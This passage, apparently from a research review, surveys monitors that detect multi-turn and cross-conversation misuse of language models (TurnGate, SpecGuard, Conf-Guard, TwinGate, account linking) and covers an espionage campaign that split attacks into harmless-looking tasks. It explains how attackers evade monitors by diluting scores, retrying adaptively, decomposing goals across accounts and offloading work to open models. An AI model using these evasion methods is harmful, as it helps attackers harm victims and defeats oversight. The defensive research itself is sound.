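When Aquilina and colleagues had models check for delusions, a false alarm only changed how the model answered. A conversation monitor may withhold a reply or end the conversation, so its false alarms are worse for users. But if the monitor doesn't act until the evidence is conclusive, the user may already have the dangerous reply.

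### How a small error rate adds up

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 conversations are malicious and a monitor catches 90 of them. If it also raises a false alarm in 0.5% of the other 999,900, that makes about 5,000 false alarms. Only 90 of the 5,090 alarms, or 1.8%, are correct. In general,

$$\text{share of alarms that are correct} = \frac{mc}{mc + (1-m)f}$$

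where $m$ is the share of conversations that are malicious, $c$ is the share of those that the monitor catches, and $f$ is the false-alarm rate among the rest.

| False-alarm rate per conversation | False alarms per million conversations | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 15% |
| 0.009% | 90 | 50% |

Catching all 100 attackers instead of 90 would raise the 1.8% only to 2.0%. When attackers are this rare, that percentage depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate.

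A rate per turn is also much worse than the same rate per conversation. If every turn has an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, the share of harmless 20-turn conversations with at least one is

$$1 - 0.995^{20} \approx 9.5\%$$

Anthropic's figure of 0.05% for its final classifier system is a rate per query. If flags were independent, about 1% of conversations with 20 queries would contain one. In practice, false alarms probably cluster, because a nurse who asks about overdoses may trigger the monitor several times in one conversation. The monitor would then interrupt fewer people, but interrupt them repeatedly.

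An alarm could trigger a second, slower check instead of ending the conversation. If that check confirmed 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, 81 true and 50 false alarms would remain in the main example, so 62% of the remaining alarms would be correct. That assumes the second check doesn't share the first one's mistakes, which is doubtful when both read the same transcript. Another option is to warn the model and let it answer. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) describes a separate moderator that does this, and reports a 51.2% reduction in attack success with little effect on the model's capabilities.

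### Adding up the risk of each turn

A simple monitor scores the risk of each turn and combines the scores. Averaging them is a bad idea. Suppose one conversation has nine turns that score 0.1 and then a decisive turn that scores 0.9, while all ten turns of another conversation, perhaps about medicines, score 0.2. Their averages are

$$\frac{9 \times 0.1 + 0.9}{10} = 0.18 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{10 \times 0.2}{10} = 0.20$$

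so the harmless conversation looks riskier. An attacker could lower the average further with more small talk. After 39 harmless turns, the same decisive turn would bring it to only 0.12. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites an analysis that reaches the same conclusion, that averaging the risk of each turn is insufficient by construction.

A decaying sum gives recent turns more weight. In its simplest form,

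$$R_t = s_t + dR_{t-1}$$

where $s_t$ is the score for the current turn and $d$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the previous total carries over. With $d = 0.5$, the conversation with the decisive turn ends at about 1.0 and the other at about 0.4, which is the right order. *THRD* (2026) uses a more elaborate score of this general kind. *Cognitive Firewall* describes it as combining the risk of each turn, the history and an evaluation of the reply, with older evidence counting for less.

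Decay also weakens evidence that is still relevant. If the nut allergy at turn 2 of the baking conversation scores 0.8, it contributes only $0.8 \times 0.5^3 = 0.1$ by the almond question at turn 5. Setting $d$ to 0.95 would preserve much more of that score, but harmless turns scoring 0.1 each would then push the total towards 2.0 if they continued indefinitely. No single value of $d$ suits both a short conversation with one important fact and a long one with many trivial ones.

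Adding up risk scores across turns helps only when the individual turns look mild. *HRGuard* (2026), a safeguard against relationship manipulation, can act on the current turn's score, a cumulative score, or both. The three versions performed almost identically because the attackers' individual turns already scored well above the thresholds. The comparison is rough, since it applied the rules to existing scores without rerunning the conversations, but it suggests that a cumulative score can be redundant.

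*THRD* found that single-turn checks could detect one of its two multi-turn attacks but were less effective against the other, which escalated across turns. The paper compared its defence with two designed for single messages, applied separately at each turn. Its defence may well have beaten them because it reads the conversation history, and the decaying score might have contributed little.

### Rules about the order of events

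SpecGuard, which Li, Chen and colleagues published in October 2026, accounts for earlier risk without turning it into a number. It checks whether certain events have happened in a forbidden order. Its ten rules use 15 facts about a turn, such as whether the user asked for practical steps, whether the reply contains procedural detail, and whether the reply is a refusal. A program finds evidence for these facts with 52 fixed text matchers.

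Each rule then works like a small machine with two or three states. For a rule about neighbouring turns, the machine first checks each turn for the first event, such as a user stating a harmful aim. When it finds one, it checks the next turn for the second event, such as substantive help after a request to continue. If the second event occurs, the rule has matched. If not, the machine goes back to checking for the first event, unless that event has just happened again, in which case it checks the following turn for the second.

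SpecGuard holds the model's reply in a private buffer during this check and shows it to the user only if no rule matches. It also records which words and turns completed the rule, so a reviewer can see why the conversation stopped. Li, Chen and colleagues prove that the machines carry out the rules correctly, but their proof doesn't cover the text matchers, which might still miss an unusual phrasing.

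In three test collections with 10,075 conversations, SpecGuard caught 90.7% to 98.4% of the positive conversations. Its false-alarm rates were 2.8%, 3.6% and 10.7%. Even the lowest rate would mean about 28,000 false alarms in the illustrative million conversations, although ordinary traffic would probably set off fewer than safety-test conversations do.

Li, Chen and colleagues also tested how much the rules about neighbouring turns contribute. When they added these to the four single-turn rules, the monitor caught 25, 172 and 184 more positive conversations in the three collections, with only 1, 14 and 5 more false alarms. The extra catches were only about 1%, 9% and 12% of the total, so most violations in these collections were apparent within one exchange, at least with the help of summary facts about earlier turns. The full monitor also caught more conversations by their midpoint than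 the single-turn rules alone.

### Blocking the reply that completes the harm

TurnGate, the monitor in *One Turn Too Late* (May 2026), has the most precise definition of acting in time. Let $g$ be the user's harmful goal, and let $x_t$ be the conversation so far, the new message and the reply that the model has drafted. The turn to block is

$$t^* = \min\{t : \mathrm{Suff}(x_t, g) = 1\}$$

where $\mathrm{Suff}$ is 1 if $x_t$ contains enough information for a capable person to achieve $g$. In a harmless conversation no turn meets this condition, and $t^*$ is infinite.

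Blocking at $t^*$ withholds the last missing piece of information, but blocking earlier would also stop honest users who ask the same opening questions. The draft reply matters because the same question can get either a general answer or usable instructions, and a monitor that reads only the user's messages cannot detect which one the model will give.

The point of completion isn't always clear, since an expert needs fewer pieces than a beginner. *One Turn Too Late* therefore treats its labels as estimates. TurnGate also has no access to $g$ when it runs, so it has to learn from examples what a nearly complete harmful plan looks like.

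#### Matched harmless conversations

To make those examples, the team took 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests in each of two fields, chemistry and cybersecurity. An attacking program pursued each harmful request by asking a commercial model a series of innocent-looking questions. After each reply, a judge checked whether the user now had enough information, and the conversation ended once they did. A second model then confirmed that the last turn was sufficient and the one before it was not.

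The harmless requests use much of the same technical vocabulary as the harmful ones, so a monitor can't do well just by reacting to alarming words. A program pursued both kinds of request in the same way until it had a full answer. It produced 20 conversations per request, for a total of 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations. All conversations from one request went into the same part of the data, so the test used requests that weren't in TurnGate's training data.

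TurnGate is a 4-billion-parameter model that reads $x_t$ and answers "pass" or "block". In the first stage of training, it learned the correct answer for each turn. In the second, it was rewarded for passing turns before $t^*$ and blocking at $t^*$, and penalized for blocking too early, letting the decisive reply through, or blocking anything in a harmless conversation. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) applies a related idea to the chat model itself, training it to intervene earlier while staying helpful.

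#### Detection and over-refusal

The comparison included several other monitors, and most of them also read the full history and the draft reply:

| Monitor | Harmless conversations blocked | Harmful: blocked at $t^*$ | Harmful: blocked early | Harmful: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Qwen Guard | 13.7% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.2, asked to judge the exchange | 17.4% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% |
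| GPT-5.2, user messages only | 35.2% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
| Same base model, labels for whole conversations | 39.1% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% |
| TurnGate, first stage only | 16.0% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
| TurnGate, both stages | 16.6% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |

TurnGate stopped 82.3% of the harmful conversations by the turn at which they contained enough to cause harm. About half of those blocks came before that turn. An early block doesn't help the attacker, but it means TurnGate reacted to a conversation that might still have come from an honest user.

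TurnGate blocked about one in six harmless conversations, which the paper describes as low over-refusal. That rate would be intolerable in ordinary use, but these conversations were deliberately difficult, so the rate is a poor guide to how often TurnGate would interrupt someone asking for a recipe. In one example, an academic discussion of the sociology of drug trafficking, three other monitors each blocked a different turn, while TurnGate let the conversation finish. The project's web page, *Benign vs. Harmful Interactions* (2026), shows a chemistry discussion that TurnGate also let finish.

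A monitor can appear to improve only because its scores have shifted relative to a fixed cutoff. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026), a later study that reuses TurnGate's method and data, designs its evaluation to distinguish such a shift from better ranking of harmful turns. A shift in scores can't explain much of the gain from TurnGate's second stage, because misses fell from 37.9% to 17.7% while false alarms rose only from 16.0% to 16.6%. The sizes of these changes are less certain than the number of test conversations suggests, because those conversations were developed from only about 60 harmful and 60 harmless requests.

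In another test, the attacking program responded to TurnGate live, going back and trying another route whenever a reply failed to help. After one round of five attempts, it had succeeded on 26% of the goals. After five rounds, it had succeeded on just under 68%, compared with about 77% against the next best monitor. TurnGate slows a persistent attacker but doesn't stop one, so a developer would also need to limit attempts or suspend accounts.

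#### New subjects and new attackers

Training on one field and testing on the other gives a better idea of what TurnGate has learned:

| Trained on | Tested on | Harmless conversations blocked | Harmful conversations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | 7.1% | 20.8% |
| Chemistry | Cybersecurity | 13.7% | 50.3% |
| Chemistry | Chemistry | 2.6% | 11.8% |
| Cybersecurity | Chemistry | 26.1% | 41.2% |

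Misses more than doubled in one direction and more than tripled in the other, although *One Turn Too Late* calls the loss moderate. A monitor trained on cybersecurity also blocked ten times as many harmless chemistry conversations as one trained on chemistry. TurnGate still beat the other monitors in this test, so it seems to learn something general about how a harmful plan comes together, but much of its skill is specific to the field it was trained on.

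Oddly, each single-field monitor blocked far fewer harmless conversations in its own field than the combined monitor did overall. If further tests confirm this, a developer might do better with several specialised monitors than with one general one.

In other live tests, TurnGate reduced attack success in 10 of 12 categories from other collections of harmful goals. It made no difference to economic harm or to one collection's malware and hacking category. Theicon latter result is surprising because TurnGate was trained partly on cybersecurity. TurnGate also helped protect Gemini 3.1 Pro, although its training conversations came from GPT-5.2, and it reduced the success of a different attacking program by a smaller amount.

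### A threshold with a statistical guarantee

Most monitors need a threshold, and developers often settle for an arbitrary one such as 0.5. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, propose a way to choose the threshold so that it comes with a guarantee:

$$\Pr[\text{no unsafe reply reaches the user}] \ge \gamma$$

Conf-Guard (November 2026) works with any score that changes during the conversation. The developer picks $\gamma$, and the probability applies to a new malicious conversation.

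The developer first collects $n$ malicious conversations and marks where each one first produced something unsafe. The developer then chooses the most lenient threshold that would have stopped at least $(n+1)\gamma$ of them in time. With 99 conversations and $\gamma = 0.9$, the threshold has to stop 90. With only five conversations, it would have to stop 5.4, which is impossible, so the method stops every conversation, including those of ordinary users. This still satisfies the guarantee, which doesn't limit false alarms.

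The guarantee assumes that the collected conversations and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. In practice, the new attacker has to come from the same pool as the earlier ones. The turns within a conversation don't have to be exchangeable, so an attacker may change tactics from one message to the next, as long as the attackers in the collected conversations did too.

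This assumption fails when attackers adapt to the monitor. Suppose the threshold stops 90% of attacks and the other 10% all use the same trick. Once attackers learn which conversations get through, they will copy the trick, and the monitor may then stop hardly any attacks. The 90% figure was correct only for the original pool of attackers. Even without adaptation, the guarantee covers only one conversation at a time. An attacker with ten independent conversations, each with a 10% chance of getting through, would succeed at least once with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%.

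Zhang and colleagues partly tested this weakness by setting the threshold using 10 attack strategies and testing it on 3 others. The guarantee held in most cases but not all. None of the 3 targeted Conf-Guard, so an adversary who did target it could do more damage.

How much protection Conf-Guard can guarantee depends heavily on the data. When Zhang and colleagues allowed it to stop 5% of harmless conversations, it could guarantee protection against 97% of attacks written by one language model and 85.5% of those written by another. For attacks written by people, with real chats as the harmless conversations, it could guarantee only 44.5%. It stopped 52.8% of attacks in time in that test, but there were only 89 harmless conversations, so the 5% limit amounts to about four of them. Zhang and colleagues had instructed the target model to comply easily, which keeps its own refusals from inflating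 the monitor's results.

### Signals from inside the model

A monitor can also look at what happens inside the model as it reads. The detector GradSafe pairs the user's text with a short word of agreement and calculates the gradient, which describes how small changes to the model's weights would affect the probability of that reply. Openly unsafe requests tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction, so GradSafe scores a new request by how closely its gradient matches that direction.

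In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues (2026) tested whether this signal is still useful when a user spreads a request over several turns. They applied GradSafe to 537 jailbreak conversations written by people. Their main measure is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, so 50% is no better than guessing.

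The result was 98% with 183 harmless conversations written by a language model, but 76% with 2,000 real chats. A threshold that wrongly flagged 8.7% of the artificial conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones. Some of the difference arose because the artificial conversations were shorter, and a few of the real chats contained jailbreak attempts, so not every flag was a mistake. Still, a developer who relied on the artificial conversations would have blocked almost everyone.

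Reading more of the conversation often made matters worse. The table uses the real chats as the harmless comparison throughout:

| Model and attacks | One user message at a time | Three at a time | All user messages together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, attacks by people | 81% | 76% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, successful Crescendo attacks | 50% | 31% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, attacks by people | 56% | 57% | 59% |

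Sheta and colleagues attribute the decline in the first row to dilution, because each harmless message pulls the gradient away from the unsafe direction. Chen, Wu and Hu found something similar in filters that read long texts. Dilution doesn't fit the results for Qwen, where reading the whole conversation worked slightly better, although no approach worked well.

On Crescendo attacks, the detector did worse than guessing. It scored ordinary chats as more dangerous than successful attacks, probably because the attacker's messages were calm and formal and the harmful material appeared only in the model's replies, which the detector doesn't process. The gradient signal therefore persists only partly across a conversation, for one model and one family of attacks.

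Activity along the refusal direction raises a different problem. Li, Zhang and colleagues noted that harmless technical discussion and creative writing also show little of it, as expected, since a model has no reason to refuse a question about sorting algorithms. Low activity indicates that the model is likely to comply, which is also true of nearly every ordinary conversation. A monitor that stopped conversations on this signal alone would stop a great many ordinary ones.

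A model's internal activity can still be useful to a monitor trained on examples of both harmful and harmless help. Anthropic's probe is trained this way for a narrow set of weapons topics, and together with a second classifier it flags few ordinary queries. The weakness comes from treating one general sign, such as the model's readiness to refuse, as a measure of danger.

### Do monitors beat a classifier with the same history?

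A monitor that reads the whole conversation should outperform a filter that reads one message, but that advantage doesn't justify building a monitor instead of an exchange classifier. A fair comparison gives the monitor and the classifier the same conversation history and draft reply.

*SpecGuard* doesn't make this comparison, because the four filters it was compared with judged each turn alone. The published comparison for *THRD* has the same limitation. *RedCoder* (2025) compares two versions of one filter and reports that the filter had almost no effect when it read single exchanges but helped somewhat when it read the full history.

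Zhang and colleagues also tested a filter, the small model Llama Guard 3 1B, with and without the conversation history. They set both versions to stop 5% of harmless conversations. The history made the filter clearly worse on four of the six test sets and made little difference on the other two. On one set, the share of attacks it missed rose from 47.6% to 73.1%. Giving a classifier more text evidently isn't enough if it hasn't learned to use that text.

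Conf-Guard did better than both of the filters that read the conversation history. But on five of the six sets, the version that Zhang and colleagues selected for checking replies was built on WildGuard, which reads only the current exchange. Their other score, which measures how unusual a reply is, also ignores the history. Conf-Guard's success is mostly evidence for choosing thresholds carefully. It also suggests that many of the test attacks could be recognised from a single exchange, even though the program that wrote most of them had instructions to be subtle.

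*One Turn Too Late* provides the most direct comparison. Llama Guard and Qwen Guard received the same history and draft replies as TurnGate and missed most of the harmful conversations. But neither had been trained to detect a plan built from harmless-looking parts, so training data partly explains the gap. A fairer comparison is between the full version of TurnGate and one with only the first stage of training, since both use the same base model, input and examples. The first-stage version scored 0.610 and the full version 0.699 on a combined measure of leaving harmless conversations alone and stopping harmful ones at the right time.

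Both versions of TurnGate are effectively exchange classifiers, because they reread the transcript and the draft reply at every turn and carry no estimate of risk forward. Unlike an ordinary exchange classifier, TurnGate is trained to judge whether the draft reply would complete something harmful. The results support training classifiers to make this judgment, at least when a user splits a harmful goal into parts within one conversation. They don't show that storing a separate risk estimate helps, which fits the earlier point that the transcript already contains all the information such an estimate could use.

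Nobody has yet compared TurnGate with a classifier as heavily trained as Anthropic's. Their published false-alarm rates don't show which is better, because TurnGate's 16.6% comes from conversations chosen to be confusing and Anthropic's 0.05% from live queries, most of which had nothing to do with weapons. TurnGate, SpecGuard and Conf-Guard have no published false-alarm rates from live traffic, and test data may not predict them well, since the gradient detector's performance collapsed on real chats.

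## When the harmful plan is spread over several conversations

TurnGate blocks the reply that would complete a harmful plan, but it can only recognise that reply if the rest of the plan is in the same conversation. A user who asks for each part in a fresh conversation never gives it the chance. In TurnGate's notation, with $g$ for the goal and $C_1, \dots, C_n$ for the separate conversations,

$$\mathrm{Suff}(C_i, g) = 0 \text{ for every } i, \qquad \mathrm{Suff}(C_1 \cup \dots \cup C_n,\ g) = 1$$

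Suppose Maya's friends are planning a surprise party for her. She asks one friend about Saturday, and he says he's busy from seven. She asks another whether the new Italian restaurant is any good, and he says he'll know after the weekend. She asks a third about bakers, and he recommends the one making the cake for her party. All three would have refused to answer "Is there a party?", and none of them became less discreet as they talked. Even a perfect memory of their own conversations with Maya wouldn't have helped them keep the secret unless they compared notes.

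When a harmful plan is spread over several conversations, guarding the state of each conversation may not help, because the model's interpretive state doesn't have to shift. Exchange classifiers don't catch the plan either, because each reply is harmless on its own and they correctly pass it. Making the model steadier doesn't help, since it is already behaving as it should.

### How much a monitor has to see

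Li, Wulianghai and colleagues argue that the scope a monitor needs widens from one turn to a whole conversation, and then to linked conversations when an attacker splits the goal and combines the answers elsewhere. They support the claim about split goals with analysis alone. Their experiments covered only attacks within a single conversation, because they found no implementations of the other kinds that suited a controlled comparison. If every part is harmless on its own, an experiment is hardly necessary, since no single conversation contains anything to find. But real plans may not divide so cleanly, and the parts may leave traces that a monitor can detect.

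### Linking conversations

The simplest way to link conversations is by account. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, first tested how well a filter could identify individual parts of a harmful question. The filter, Llama Guard, ranked a part of a harmful question above a part of an acceptable one only 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Their account-level monitor scores every prompt a user sends, keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious, and has a language model judge them together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the ranking score rose from 71% for single prompts to 86% for users.

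Keeping the most suspicious prompts works better than keeping the latest ones, because an attacker can ask harmless questions until the suspicious prompts are no longer among the latest. But enough harmless questions considerably raised the false-alarm rate for every classifier tested. The method also assumes that the provider can trace all of a person's prompts to one account.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares conversations across accounts. A monitor first scores how suspicious each request is, using only the conversation it came from. A second program converts that conversation into a list of numbers representing its meaning and groups it with similar earlier ones from any account. If the request looks fairly suspicious, or if the group contains several moderately suspicious conversations,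 a language model reads the most suspicious conversations in the group together and decides whether to refuse the request. This last step is rare, so about 99% of requests are barely delayed.

The system was tested on simulated traffic, with cybersecurity exercises split into parts and hidden among ordinary coding and web conversations. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its requests.

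| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Linked conversations | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Linked conversations | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Linked conversations | 85.0% | 4.30% |

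Linking conversations clearly helped, and it also caught attacks about 30% earlier. But the monitor that read one conversation at a time did much better than we would expect from the argument about scope. The plans evidently didn't split into parts that all looked harmless, and an attack made of many requests gives a monitor many chances to flag a suspicious one.

The false alarms are a bigger worry. Even a false-alarm rate of 1.47% means refusing about one harmless conversation in 68, and *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) says that a provider can realistically stop or escalate only a small fraction of harmless traffic. Real traffic presumably contains far more than 100 harmless conversations for each attack. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues report that the advantage of linking narrows as the volume of harmless traffic becomes very large, and they say that their monitor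 doesn't solve the problem.

Six people then spent two months attacking the system with full knowledge of how it worked. They found that the parts of one attack could end up in neighbouring groups, which delayed the review. The team therefore changed the system to check several related groups at once. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people reuse variations of the same jailbreak in different accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other conversations, but extra text within one conversation soon stopped helping.

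The benchmark paper cites an experiment by Hills and colleagues in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over several code submissions. Monitors that just received more history missed the task, and only a monitor that tracked how suspicion built up caught it. This is some evidence for storing a running estimate of risk, evidence that the TurnGate comparison did not provide.

### When the provider can't tell who is asking

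Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, assumed that account information is useless because attackers can keep changing accounts. They trained a small model to place the parts of one harmful goal close together even when they concern different subjects. TwinGate blocks a new request if the model places it close enough to an earlier one. It caught more than 76% of harmful goals while wrongly blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. When it caught a harmful goal, the first block came on average between the second and third parts.

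Four months later, the same lead author and other colleagues published a much less hopeful result. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten policies, including TwinGate and no defence. The tests used 91 programming tasks that models refuse when asked outright, and 11,393 honest requests for the same pieces of code. The limits allowed a policy to refuse at most 1% of those honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Every policy either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. On unfamiliar kinds of task, the policies that stayed within the limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed at the first attempt and all of them by the second.

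Sun, Zhao and colleagues also prove that better language understanding can't fix this. If three strangers asked Maya's three questions for their own reasons and never spoke to each other, the friends would hear exactly what they would have heard if Maya had sent the strangers. Any rule for answering has to treat the two cases alike, because they differ only in whether somebody later combines the answers.

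They also work out what protection costs in refused honest requests. If the attacker has one attempt and the provider can't distinguish the attacker's requests from honest ones, the lowest achievable success rate for an attack on a single task is

$$\max\left\{0,\ 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right\}$$

Here $D$ is the number of honest requests for the least popular part of the plan, and $B$ is the number of honest requests the provider blocks on average. Suppose a plan has three parts, which 10, 20 and 50 honest people also want. The provider can stop the plan for certain, while refusing the fewest honest people, by refusing everyone who asks for the first part, which turns away 10. Turning away five on average would stop the attack half the time. In the study's data, even a provider that knew exactly which piece of code each request would supply had to refuse 17.5% of the honest requests for the same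 help to guarantee protection for all 91 tasks.

Accounts can reduce the number of honest requests the provider has to refuse. If honest users keep returning under established accounts and the attacker has to use new ones, the provider can block new accounts. In the most favourable setup, this stopped every single-attempt attack while refusing about 0.8% of honest requests. With refusals limited to 1%, however, attackers succeeded 37% of the time when they could try twice and 92% of the time when they could try sixteen times.

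The tasks and the honest requests were both artificial, and nobody knows how many real users want the same pieces of help as an attacker. If hardly any honest users need some essential part of a plan, $D$ in the formula is small and the provider can refuse that part to everyone. Such low demand is more plausible for some weapons than for ordinary programming.

### An espionage campaign in pieces

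Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The group's software divided each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, gave them to separate instances of Claude, and combined the results across sessions. The operators also claimed to work for genuine security firms that were testing defences, and a model more sceptical of that claim might have refused some of the tasks.

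Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025, when sustained activity triggered its detection systems. At its peak, the group made several requests a second, which no human tester could do, though Anthropic doesn't specify which signal led to the detection. Its threat intelligence team investigated the extent of the operation over the next ten days, using Claude to analyse much of the data. The team banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. The review came too late to protect the organisations already breached. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so the length of the delay before detection is unknown.

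The case suggests that real attackers may be easier to link than the ones in Sun, Zhao and colleagues' model, who can keep their identities completely separate. A large operation leaves traces in its volume and timing, and hiding them takes effort and money. But Anthropic can only report the campaigns it noticed, so a more careful group could have escaped detection.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the method has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. Anthropic used automated safeguards and human-led investigations to find the 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. That total doesn't measure how many harmful accounts the company missed or how many honest users it wrongly suspected.

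### The case for and against account-level review

The main argument for reviewing accounts is that a provider has little else to examine when a plan is cleanly divided between conversations. Investigators also have more time than a filter, which has to decide while the user waits. They can compare weeks of activity, look at signals other than the text, and ask a colleague before banning anyone. Even a late ban forces an attacker to start again with new accounts.

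**Privacy.** A provider can link conversations only while it keeps them. Anthropic retains conversations with Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, so a patient attacker could wait longer than that between parts. Keeping everything forever would close this gap but expose honest users. A month of someone's questions can reveal an illness, a failing marriage or a plan to leave a job, even if no single question does. Sun, Li and colleagues acknowledge that indefinite storage conflicts with privacy principles. TwinGate still worked well when its database could hold only a quarter as many entries as there were requests, because it merged similar entries. A provider could also store a short warning in place of the conversation, as OpenAI does with its safety notes, but a reviewer would then have less evidence to check whether the warning was fair.

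Investigators may also read what users wrote, and some of it may become public. According to the radio station WDBO, Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse included snippets of prompts. The snippets came from activity Anthropic had judged malicious, but an honest user under suspicion would still have good reason to worry about who was reading their conversations.

An account also doesn't reliably identify one person. An attacker can hold many accounts, and hundreds of employees may share a company's access key. In one case from that report, criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Banning the account would have stopped them, but it would also have cut off the company whose key they had stolen.

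Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where no provider monitors its use. An attacker can use it to plan the work and combine the answers, and send only the hardest parts to a stronger commercial model. In tests by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, an open model solved none of a set of difficult security exercises on its own, but solved more than a third of them with this kind of help. As open models improve, attackers will need to send fewer parts to a monitored service, so its reviewers will have fewer requests to link together.

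Security researchers are especially likely to be wrongly suspected, because much of their work resembles an attack. A class of students solving the same exercise from separate accounts could look like a coordinated campaign. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues used a policy in their tests that would have forbidden the students' work. They chose it to make the experiment possible and don't argue that providers should refuse such exercises. A wrongful ban does more damage than a wrongly blocked reply, since the user loses the whole service. An honest researcher would find it hard to prove that nobody combined the answers for a harmful purpose.

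These drawbacks are a reason to limit account review to a few severe kinds of harm and to have a person check the evidence before a ban. Sun, Zhao and colleagues suggest making the links more reliable, for example through stronger identity checks or a cost for opening new accounts. These measures would make it harder for attackers to keep replacing their accounts, but would also shut out people who can't afford the cost or have good reason to stay anonymous.
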